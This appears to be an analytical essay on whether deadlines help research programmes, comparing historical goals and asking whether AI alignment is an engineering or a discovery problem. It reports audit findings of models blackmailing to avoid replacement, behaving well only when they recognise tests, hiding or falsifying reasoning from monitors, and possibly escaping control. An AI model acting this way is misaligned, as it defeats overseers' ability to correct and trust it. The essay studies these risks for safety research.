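The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory, which holds that people do better with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy goal or an instruction to do their best. *Goal Setting and Task Performance* (Locke, Shaw and colleagues, 1980) reviewed research published since 1968 and found that 90% of studies at least partly supported this. The supporting evidence included field experiments with logging crews and typists. Goals direct people's attention, increase effort and persistence, and prompt people to look for better methods. But people also need enough ability, feedback on their progress and a goal they accept.

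The 90% figure is a share of studies and does not measure the size of the effect. Many of the laboratory tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting cards, were also things people already knew how to do, so they could do more just by trying harder. In one experiment with anagrams, no group reached even the moderate goal on average, and a harder goal did not improve performance.

Later studies found that goals help less as tasks become more complex. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) argues that a demanding target for results can harm performance when people first have to acquire knowledge, and recommends a learning goal instead, such as finding a certain number of workable methods. But this advice may not suit teams. In an experiment reported in *Goal Setting in Teams*, 80 four-person teams ran a simulated command centre. Teams with specific learning goals did worse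 than teams with specific performance goals or a general instruction to learn as much as they could. The gap widened on more complex tasks, and the researchers traced it to differences in how well team members coordinated.

A dated goal is a target for results, so this research supports using one when a team knows what to do and mainly has to do it. The support is much weaker when the team still has to discover a method. The experiments also lasted only hours or weeks, and people may not keep up extra effort for years.

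### Whether work expands to fill the time

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote in 1955, as satire, that work expands to fill the time available, which would mean that a programme without a deadline wastes time. The psychologists Elliot Aronson and Eugene Gerard tested the idea in the 1960s. In Time magazine's account, students had either five or 15 minutes to prepare a talk on smoking, then did a similar task with no time limit. Those first given five minutes again took about five, while the others took eight on average. Bryan and Locke also found in 1967 that people given more time took longer. They attributed this to goal-setting, since people aim for a faster pace when the limit is tighter.

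Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, thought the earlier results might come from flaws in the experiments. They asked students to judge four sets of photographs of faces, and told some of them before the third set that the fourth was cancelled. Those students slowed down on the third set. The researchers repeated the result twice and found it again with a different task.

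The effect does not always appear. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) paid 116 people a flat fee to solve a computer jigsaw puzzle.

| Time limit | Average time taken (minutes) | Average predicted by other people (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.24 | 3.49 |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 | 6.89 |
| None | 2.23 | – |

Differences in completion time were not statistically significant, and people with no limit were as fast as those with five minutes. They had a reason to be quick because they could leave as soon as they finished. But the people predicting their times expected the longer limit to make a large difference. In further experiments, Goswami and Urminsky found that a longer limit makes a task seem bigger, even when forecasters know the limit is random. An announced date may therefore influence outsiders' forecasts even if it is unrelated to how hard the problem is.

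Working faster also helps less with a discovery problem than with an engineering job. If a deadline makes a team work 20% faster, an engineering job that would have taken six years takes five. For a discovery problem with a 1% chance of being solved each year, the yearly chance rises to 1.2%, assuming it increases in proportion to the pace of work. The chance of a solution within four years then rises only from 3.9% to 4.7%.

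### Stretch goals

A stretch goal is a target that seems impossible with current methods. Supporters argue that it forces people to find better ones. Sitkin, See and colleagues conclude in *The paradox of stretch goals* (2011) that these goals are most tempting to the organisations least able to withstand the risks. In a later review, *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (2023), See, Miller and Sitkin write that a stretch goal helps only an organisation that has performed well recently and has resources to spare. A failing organisation has more reason to gamble, but it cannot pay for the experiments that a new method requires. In See, Miller and Sitkin's national survey, about half the respondents said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year.

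The 2011 paper offers a theory but does not test it. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports two randomised experiments in which people managed a simulated airline for ten years of game time. The first used teams of managers from an executive business course, and the second used 59 students who worked alone and could earn up to $65. The researchers analysed each team's or player's third attempt, leaving out ten teams of managers that had time for only two. The moderate goal was the median profit of earlier players who had been told to do their best, and the stretch goal was a profit that only the top 10% of those players had reached.

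| | Managers, moderate goal | Managers, stretch goal | Students, moderate goal | Students, stretch goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit goal | $60m | $315m | about $143m | about $820m |
| Median profit | $120m | $6m | $138m | $185m |
| Mean profit | $112m | $144m | $149m | $362m |
| Standard deviation | $113m | $219m | $115m | $527m |
| Share reaching the stretch goal | – | 19% | – | 13% |

The paper's text swaps the mean and median shown in its table for managers with the moderate goal, but only the table's version fits the other reported statistics.

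Stretch goals made results much more variable. A few players did extremely well, while most fell far short of the goal or came close to bankruptcy. The differences in mean and median profit were not statistically significant, but the experiments could have missed a meaningful rise or fall in typical profits because the analysis included only 39 teams of managers and 59 students, and their results varied widely.

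About 10% of the players whose results set the standard had reached that level without any target, compared with the 13% and 19% who reached it with one. The comparison is rough, because those players were not part of the randomised experiments, but it suggests that a stretch goal raised the chance of reaching that level by only a few percentage points. A team's announcement that it will do something very difficult is therefore little reason to expect that it will.

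The students' behaviour suggests why. Those with the stretch goal were more willing to take risks and more often changed a decision, such as the ticket price, by over 30% from one quarter to the next. When their new strategies failed, many stopped trying to reach the goal. Before the third attempt, commitment to the assigned goal averaged 4.0 on a ten-point scale among students with the stretch goal, compared with 6.1 among those with the moderate goal. From these scores and earlier results, Gary and colleagues estimated that the stretch-goal students were really aiming for a profit 47% below the official target. Research programmes may likewise keep an ambitious slogan while working towards a smaller result.

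Greater variability can be useful to a funder who backs many teams and needs only one to succeed. If ten teams each had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be a 75% chance that at least one succeeded. A government with a single programme would have only a 13% chance. Gary and colleagues make a similar point about venture capital, where one very successful company can pay for many failures.

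The airline game is a useful test of ambitious goals but a weak guide to deadlines, because every player had the same ten simulated years. Players also had profitable strategies to find and could start over after a failure, whereas a research team may be looking for a method that does not exist, and each failed attempt uses up real years. A bold goal can also bring a real programme more money and staff, as dates may have done for disease eradication, but players with stretch goals received no extra resources.

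*Using Stretch Goals to Boost Team Creativity?* (2026) notes that some studies suggest stretch goals encourage creativity, but that evidence for this in teams is "surprisingly scarce".

### Time pressure in laboratories and companies

Scientists under deadlines are not necessarily less productive. For *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers*, Andrews and Farris surveyed about 100 staff of a NASA research division in 1965 and again five years later. They asked how much time people spent working under pressure from others, such as deadlines. Senior colleagues judged how useful each person's work had been to the organisation.

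Pressure in 1965 correlated at 0.49 with usefulness over the next five years. People who had spent at least half their time under no pressure later ranked, on average, at the 34th percentile for usefulness, while those who had spent at least half under great pressure ranked at the 74th. Usefulness in 1965 correlated at only 0.10 with later pressure, so managers do not seem to have simply given more deadlines to people who had already proved useful.

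This study covers real research over five years, which makes it more relevant to long programmes than a laboratory task. But Andrews and Farris did not assign the pressure at random, and ambitious people may have sought out urgent work. The scientists who performed well also wanted more pressure. Scientists under far more pressure than they wanted scored low on innovation, though not on usefulness. Another study, of 22 laboratories, found no significant relationship between time pressure and performance. In the NASA division, only 8% of staff spent at least half their time under great pressure, so the results are weak evidence about programmes that keep staff under such pressure for years.

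In a study published in 2002, Teresa Amabile of Harvard Business School and her colleagues collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 people on 22 project teams at seven American companies. They looked for signs of creative thinking, such as having a new idea. People were 45% less likely to think creatively on days when they rated time pressure at the top of a seven-point scale than on other days, and creative thinking was also less common over the next two days. People nevertheless tended to feel more creative under pressure, so a team's own impression of whether a deadline helps may be unreliable.

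Some people were still creative under severe pressure when they believed that the work was urgent and could concentrate on it without interruption. On most high-pressure days, however, people had to deal with meetings, unrelated requests and changes of plan. Research directors who set a tight date may therefore do less harm if they also remove the team's other duties. The diaries recorded day-to-day pressure, so these findings may not apply to a date several years away, which may put little pressure on anyone until the last year.

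The results of the NASA and diary studies may differ partly because being useful to an employer is different from having new ideas. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, separates the quality of a group's work from how much it does for the time spent, and finds that pressure generally harms quality because it limits people's capacity to think. Pressure can also have opposite effects on the same person, and an average over all employees could hide both. *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity* (Yu and Wang, 2022), a survey of 342 pairs of employees and supervisors, linked time pressure to lower creativity through burnout, but to higher creativity through employees' redesigning their own jobs.

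### Which problems researchers choose

Researchers who have to show results soon have a reason to choose problems they already know how to solve. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso looked for this effect in 2011 by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supports selected scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. It also gives those it drops two years of reduced funding. Standard NIH grants last about three to five years, pay for a project described in advance and are harder to renew after a failure.

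Economists compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled the investigators'. After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Their research topics also changed more, which suggests they explored new directions.

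Compared with similar NIH-funded scientists, Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work. Azoulay and his colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators took more risks. But the investigators published 39% more papers overall, so the share of reports cited this little was about the same in both groups. The rise in highly cited papers and the change in topics are better evidence that they chose different problems.

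The institute picked scientists it thought would do exceptional work, so its judgement may explain some of the difference. It also gave them more money, and the study cannot separate the effect of money from the effects of longer funding, freedom and tolerance of failure. This is still probably the most relevant evidence for multi-year research, because it concerns leading scientists trying to make discoveries over many years.

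The evidence concerns short reviews, but a distant public goal need not involve them. A funder could set a public goal ten years away and leave researchers alone until then. But if it demands visible progress every year, it may push them towards the parts of the problem they can already solve. The programme would then look on schedule at each review while the hardest question remained open.

### How carefully researchers check their results

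Researchers in a race have a deadline that depends on their rivals. In *Race to the Bottom*, a 2025 journal article, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied such races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their structures in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Outsiders can use these measures to study whether competition lowers quality, while in most fields they have to rely on opinions or citations.

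Scientists who spend longer on a protein structure can improve it, but they run a greater risk that another team will publish first. In earlier work, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a structure received about 20% fewer citations. More important proteins attract more teams, which gives each team a stronger reason to hurry.

Hill and Stein used what scientists knew before each protein structure was solved to estimate how important it was likely to seem. The more promising structures attracted more competition, were completed faster and were of lower quality. Quality could also be lower because important proteins are harder to work with, so Hill and Stein looked at structures from large publicly funded consortia, whose scientists had less to gain from being first. The link between importance and low quality was weaker there, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the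 link.

Fixed deadlines may do less damage than races. A team with three years to finish can use all three to improve its work, while a team in a race has a reason to publish as soon as it has something acceptable. But the two often occur together. The leaders of the Human Genome Project brought their draft forward partly because of competition from Celera. The hurry did little lasting harm to the sequence because everyone knew it was a draft and the laboratories had the money to continue.

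Hurried work is more dangerous when nobody can measure its quality or when people will rely on it immediately. Apollo's managers met their deadline partly by cutting test flights, but they could still see from each remaining flight whether the rocket worked. A research team that must declare a problem solved by a certain date, without an equivalent test, may stop checking too early, and outsiders may not find out until the solution fails.

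## Whether alignment is an engineering problem or a discovery problem

The goals that programmes met on time differ from those they missed, often in ways a forecaster could have seen beforehand. The table compares 14 cases on five features that also matter for alignment. A principle counts as shown if somebody had already demonstrated the basic method, and failures count as survivable if the programme could try again.

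| Case | Principle shown at the start | Success plain to see | Money and people could speed it up | Target stayed still | Failures survivable | First date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams and railways | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | About 80% late |
| James Webb Space Telescope | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Not after launch | Missed |
| Moon landing by 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Met |
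| Human genome by 2005 | Yes, but too costly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | Mostly | Yes, in a trial | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Met, but doses late |
| Cancer cure by 1976 | No | Partly | Little | Partly | Yes | Missed |
| HIV vaccine by 2007 | No | Yes, in a trial | Little | No, the virus mutates | Yes | Missed |
| Fusion plant by 2000 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Missed |
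| Smallpox by 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten months late |
| Malaria, from 1955 | In some regions | Mostly | Partly | No, resistance spread | Mostly | Missed |
| Polio by 2000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Missed |
| Computer chess champion by 1967 | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | 30 years late |
| AI research intern by 2026 | Mostly | No | Yes | No, defined at the end | Yes | Met |
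| Riemann hypothesis | No | Yes, by proof | Little before AI | Yes | Yes | None set |

All four programmes that met their dates relied on a principle that had largely been demonstrated beforehand, and more money and people could speed up their work. A cancer cure, an HIV vaccine, a fusion plant and a computer chess champion all still needed a discovery, and none arrived by its date. A demonstrated principle did not guarantee success, since dam builders, the Webb telescope's managers and the polio campaign all had one and were still late.

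Having a clear test of success made less difference. Anyone can see whether a fusion plant is supplying electricity, but that did not help anyone build one sooner. A vague test may even make a goal more likely to be declared met, since OpenAI both defined its research intern and judged whether it had built one.

People who fill in such a table already know how each case ended, which can bias their ratings, as it may have biased those of RAND's experts. The table also contains almost no evidence about programmes that cannot survive a failure, because nearly all the programmes in it could try again. The closest cases are NASA's planetary missions, which launched almost on schedule but often failed.

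Researchers disagree about how alignment would score on several of these features, above all on whether anyone has demonstrated a method that would work on systems more capable than people.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published a chart that divides the possible difficulty of alignment into five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Curves show how people with different views spread their probability over these levels. The curve for Anthropic peaks between steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible, according to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Dearnaley, 2026), an essay that tries to put numbers on the scale.

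Apollo was mostly an engineering problem and P versus NP is a discovery problem. Steam engines were a mixture of the two. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, more than a century before physicists began to work out thermodynamics, the theory that explains such machines. Engineers built useful engines without the theory, but many exploded. Dearnaley therefore counts only the work of making the engines safe.

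| Problem | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 | 1971 to 2026 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 2001 to 2026 |

Language models produced all these estimates. For alignment, Dearnaley asked versions of Claude and ChatGPT several times. ChatGPT's highest range began at about 12,000, where Claude's highest range ended. He could not find a clear reason for the difference, and briefly considered whether one of the models was deliberately giving wrong estimates. He then combined the lowest and highest figures.

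The rocketry estimate is plausible, because NASA and its contractors employed about 411,000 people at the end of 1965, and eight years at that level would come to 3.3 million person-years. The steam engine estimate is shakier. Most of it is the work of boiler inspectors, which Dearnaley puts at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. But the calculation in a note beside that figure, 500 to 1,500 inspectors times 45 years, gives 22,500 to 67,500. The lower figure may account for fewer inspectors in the early years, but Dearnaley doesn't explain it.

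He then asks how far each field had got after as much work as alignment has had. Steam engineers had safety valves, regular inspections and much of the theory by about 1870, after 3,600 person-years, and had nearly finished after 27,000. Rocketry had reached the V-2 missile by 1945, after 3,600 person-years, and reached 27,000 in 1954, four years before NASA's programmes began. Dearnaley judges that alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at the same point, but more advanced than rocketry was. He concludes that alignment will probably take more work than steam engine safety and less than rocketry.

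This comparison depends on what he calls a gut feeling about how far alignment has progressed. He puts it at about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if the more routine work is left out. If so, the whole job would take between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, well short of Apollo's total.

The scale places P versus NP above Apollo, but this cannot reflect the amount of work, because mathematicians have spent less time on P versus NP than engineers spent on boilers. Dearnaley recognises this, and says that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking that money cannot buy. Counting person-years cannot show whether alignment needs one.

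### Finishing in time

Dearnaley hopes the work will be finished within about five years, before anyone builds a system far more capable than people. He assumes the field is growing by 20% a year. At that rate, its total work by then would be about two and a half times today's (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5), taking it from 10% to 25% complete, or from 20% to 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year immediately, the total would be four times today's, or 40% to 80% complete, depending on the starting point. He concludes that the field will not finish in time at its current rate, and proposes faster growth and, if possible, a delay in building such systems.

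At 20% growth, the same arithmetic puts the finishing date about nine years away if the field is 20% done, and nearly 13 years away if it is 10% done. But the share of work completed can be a poor guide, as it was for the Human Genome Project, which sped up as sequencing became cheaper. AI could make alignment research cheaper too. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the total amount of work is known. If an essential idea is missing, doubling the field's staff may not double its progress.

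### The case for engineering

Dearnaley thinks most safety work consists of adding layers of precautions, studying failures and patching holes until a system is safe enough. He expects alignment to resemble air safety or nuclear safety more than cryptography, where everything can depend on one hard idea. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Barak (2026) also doubts that alignment lacks only one clever idea. He thinks researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, and that this will take many rounds of experiments.

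The best evidence for this view comes from 2025. Anthropic tests its models partly with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it is about to be shut down, and another judges the result. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), by the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reports that models released in September and November 2025 did much better on these audits than those released in May. Earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced this kind of behaviour to almost nothing, and it stayed there. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period.

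These gains came while companies were expanding reinforcement learning, which many researchers had expected to make models more deceptive. Part of the improvement could have come from models recognising tests and behaving well during them. Leike's team examined the internals of its November model to estimate this effect, and removed some training data that had made the model more suspicious of tests. He thinks the effect was small compared with the improvement, though he can't say whether this is true of other companies' models.

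Some researchers have become much less worried about AI risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, which is still far above the risk anyone would accept from a bridge or an aircraft.

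### The case for a missing discovery

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for more than two decades, thinks the field lacks basic understanding. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts a huge network of numbers until its outputs look right. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers, or give it a chosen goal and verify that the goal is there. Developers can correct behaviour they see without knowing what produces it.

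MIRI uses human evolution to illustrate the danger. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food and who went on to invent junk food. Dearnaley draws a more hopeful lesson from the same process. He knows that hormones such as oxytocin attach him to his wife and child, and he is content to leave it that way, so a simple mechanism can evidently keep motivating a mind that fully understands it. But he admits that he never became a sperm donor, which would have spread his genes further. This supports MIRI's point that the motives a process produces may not be the ones it was selecting for.

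*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, compares alignment to alchemy. Alchemists in the year 1100 could have proposed half a dozen ways of turning lead into gold, and none would have worked, because they knew nothing about atomic nuclei. Having many plans is not reassuring if they all depend on the same missing knowledge. Sol Spiegelman had made much the same objection to the War on Cancer.

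The supplement also describes *Titan*, a tourist submarine whose owners fitted sensors to warn them if the hull began to fail. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and the submarine imploded the following June, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies likewise have measurements but no theory of what they mean. However, outside engineers had warned the company years earlier, which weakens the comparison. The owners ignored existing knowledge, so the failure was one of management more than of science.

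A goal's difficulty also depends on what is still missing when work starts. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* imagines trying to reach the Moon from the year 1400, when people would first have had to invent modern physics, chemistry and the systematic search for knowledge. MIRI believes alignment is closer to that position than to NASA's in 1961. MIRI expects the decisive problems to appear only in systems too capable to experiment on safely, so the progress of 2025 can't refute its view, and the view is hard to test before it matters.

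### The hard part may still lie ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models fairly well aligned. If developers only had to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, he would rate the problem as trivial or about as hard as the steam engine. But he thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still quite possible, and he doesn't rule out something close to P versus NP.

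He divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment, as he uses the term, means overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. Developers had not yet faced this in late 2025, because they could still read what a model had done and judge it. Inner alignment means making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Developers had met this problem only in an easy form, with models that often wrote their bad intentions in plain English.

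In early 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways in which inner alignment might fail catastrophically.

| Possible cause | His estimate in early 2024 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces harmful goals by itself | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Long tasks in the real world reward gaining power and resources | 20–25% | Hardly tested |

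The third worried him most. A model trained to run a business for years, for example, would learn that money and influence help with almost anything. It might also learn to appear aligned so that nobody would change its goals. Companies had done little training of this kind, so the lack of recorded cases was not reassuring.

The evidence from 2026 fits Hubinger's view better than the optimists'. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were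 anonymous and Mills gives no measurements, so this evidence is weaker than published test results. But these are the better-hidden forms of misalignment that Hubinger predicted, and they undermine the method that made the progress of 2025 possible, which was to look at what a model did and correct it.

### One attempt or many

Michael Dickens, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, objects that even an easy problem can be fatal if the first serious mistake is also the last. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building the first such vehicle knowing that any error will kill them. Most would die, although the solution is simple. He thinks an AI developer could make the same kind of mistake with a system able to escape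 the developer's control, and have no chance to correct it.

Some readers replied that Olah's scale already takes this into account, so "steam engine" means that today's methods keep working as AI becomes more capable. Others took the scale to measure total effort. If they are right, Dickens is correct that it leaves out something essential. Treating difficulty and survivability as separate features, as in the comparison of past cases, is clearer. Unfolding the Webb telescope's sunshield, for example, required no new physics, but NASA had to get it right the first time.

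People disagree about whether alignment allows only one attempt. In the discussion of *The Problem* on the web forum LessWrong, a defender of MIRI's view compares a developer to someone raising a dragon. Years of experience with a small dragon may not apply to one that can burn down the city, however slowly it grows. If 24 things change between the two stages, and experiments on the small dragon reveal 12 of them and careful thought reveals six more, the other six will come as a surprise.

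A critic in the same discussion accepts that the risk can never be zero, but denies that this makes failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places hardly affect it. Safety methods developed on a weaker AI system would likewise work on a stronger one if the differences between the systems hardly affected the methods. The most worrying difference is that the stronger system might work against its developers, and would then have reason to hide the faults they were looking for. The critic also argues that several years with AI systems of roughly human ability would make the outcome much harder to predict, since those systems could help with the research.

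Both sides may be partly right. Developers have survived every failure so far, so for now alignment resembles most of the past cases. At some level of capability, they may no longer survive a failure, and nobody knows how to tell in advance what that level is.

### A target that moves

Alignment researchers also have to deal with a new generation of models every few months. In March 2026, Barak judged that models were becoming better aligned, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes of the work people gave them. Soares expects a sudden jump in ability, which he calls the "sharp left turn", and thinks it would probably break many of a system's existing alignment properties.

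Malaria campaigners and HIV researchers also had moving targets, but they could not stop the mosquito or the virus from evolving, whereas AI companies decide when to train a more capable model. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until smaller experiments had given it more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company that pauses in this way keeps its own alignment problem from changing, though its competitors may not pause.

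Policy therefore partly determines whether the systems to be aligned keep changing. Aligning the models of 2026 would be much closer to an engineering problem than aligning whatever the companies have built by the deadline.

### Splitting the problem

Much of the disagreement comes from treating alignment as one problem, when its parts resemble different past cases.

| Part of alignment | Method demonstrated | Can people check the result? | Closest past case |
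|---|---|---|---|
| Removing misbehaviour that people can see | Yes | Mostly | Steam engine safety |
| Monitoring and containing current models | Partly | Partly, since a model may hide what it does | Malaria control |
| Building an AI system that can do trustworthy alignment research | Partly | Yes, but slowly | Human Genome Project in 1990 |
| Overseeing work that people cannot understand | No | No | Cancer research in 1971 |
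| Ensuring that a system able to escape control will not try to | No | Not safely in advance | None |

The comparisons are loose, but they explain how Leike can report rapid progress in correcting visible misbehaviour and still call the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on ways to oversee hard tasks that have no clear right answer, made little progress and does not know why. A programme that promises to solve alignment as a whole has to finish every part, so its completion date depends on the slowest one.

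Leike hopes to avoid tackling the hardest parts of alignment directly. In his plan, people only have to build a system that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still check its work, because it would be in their own field. The system would then work out how to align its more capable successors. By January 2026, Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. If the plan works, an engineering project would produce the system that makes the missing discovery.

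Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people will still have to work on the hard parts, partly because the automated researcher must itself be aligned and partly because a race between companies may leave it too little time. A commenter on Leike's article adds that human scientists catch each other's mistakes because they make different ones, while a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same mistakes.

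AI systems have recently solved famous mathematical problems quickly, which suggests that discovery problems need not stay slow to solve. But mathematicians could check each proof with a program. Leike's team has numerical measures for some kinds of alignment research and can have important results replicated many times. Neither the measures nor the replications test whether a system more capable than its developers is safe. An automated researcher would have to invent such a test or persuade people to do without one.

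## What the record implies for a four-year goal to align superintelligence

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, with a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which means by July 2027. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that OpenAI chose to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, over the easier target of aligning AI that matches people.

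Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They planned to have an automated alignment researcher do the hardest part of the work, an approach much like the one Leike still favours. OpenAI said it had no way to control a superintelligent system and needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". By that description, alignment was a discovery problem, although OpenAI called it a tractable machine learning problem in the same announcement.

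Unlike many dated goals, this one had a test for success. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community, so OpenAI could not simply declare success. However, it did not explain how anyone would determine whether the community was convinced. OpenAI also called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success, so the date was closer to an aspiration than a forecast. A low chance of meeting it would not show that OpenAI had been dishonest.

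### The missing computing power and the end of the team

OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the effort over the four years. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One source said nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

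Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had lasted ten months, and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

OpenAI kept much of the plan. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment among the company's three priorities. OpenAI now aims to have that researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team was due to finish the whole project.

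Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But he writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI checks for misalignment mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, and the company's tests show that this is becoming less reliable. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

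OpenAI has seven months left and will almost certainly miss the goal. The goal still counts despite the missing computing power, because OpenAI controlled the supply, just as Congress controlled the fusion budget it failed to provide after 1980.

### Four estimates from 2023

A forecaster in July 2023 could not have known any of this, but could have looked up how other dated goals had turned out.

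About 20% of rail and dam construction projects finish on time, compared with about 50% of IT projects. If rail and dam projects are the right comparison, OpenAI has about a 20% chance of meeting its four-year goal.

**New technology.** NASA programmes that started with components tested only in the laboratory slipped by 78% on average. With that slippage, a four-year programme would take 7.1 years. The curve Dubos and colleagues fitted to the data gives a mean slippage of 88% at this level, with a standard deviation of about 52 percentage points. If slippage is normally distributed, the chance of finishing on time is about 5%, since that would be 1.7 standard deviations better than average. This may be too low, because at least one of the six or so programmes at that level finished almost exactly on schedule. However, OpenAI had only "preliminary experiments" to build on, so it arguably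 started from a lower level than any of the NASA programmes.

**Discovery programmes.** Five goals that depended on an unknown method were a computer chess champion by 1967, a cancer cure by 1976, a fusion demonstration plant by 2000, an HIV vaccine by 2007 and effective prevention and treatment of Alzheimer's disease by 2025. The first four had failed by 2023, and the fifth has failed since. A success rate of zero would be a poor forecast, because five failures do not show that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

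chance of success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no successes in five cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/7, or 14%. Using only the four failures known in 2023 gives 1/6, or 17%. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every success rate equally likely. With so few cases, that assumption has a large effect. Another common choice, adding half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, gives 0.5/6, or 8%.

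These programmes also had much more time than the four years OpenAI allowed itself. Their deadlines were 6 to 20 years away, and 11.8 years on average. If a programme has a 14% chance of success in 11.8 years and the chance per year is constant, it has a 5% chance in four years.

**Conjectures.** Hisano and Sornette found that famous mathematical conjectures are solved at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a 3.9% chance of a solution within four years (1 − e^(−0.04)). Bergal reports a half-life of 117 years, which gives a 2.3% chance (1 − 2^(−4/117)).

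### Whether AI can speed up the search

An even chance of a solution within four years would require a hazard rate of 0.693/4, or about 17% a year. That is about 17 times the historical rate for conjectures, though not impossible. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 included proofs for 18% of a list of 500 prominent open problems. But a program could check those proofs, and alignment researchers have no equivalent way to check a proposed solution.

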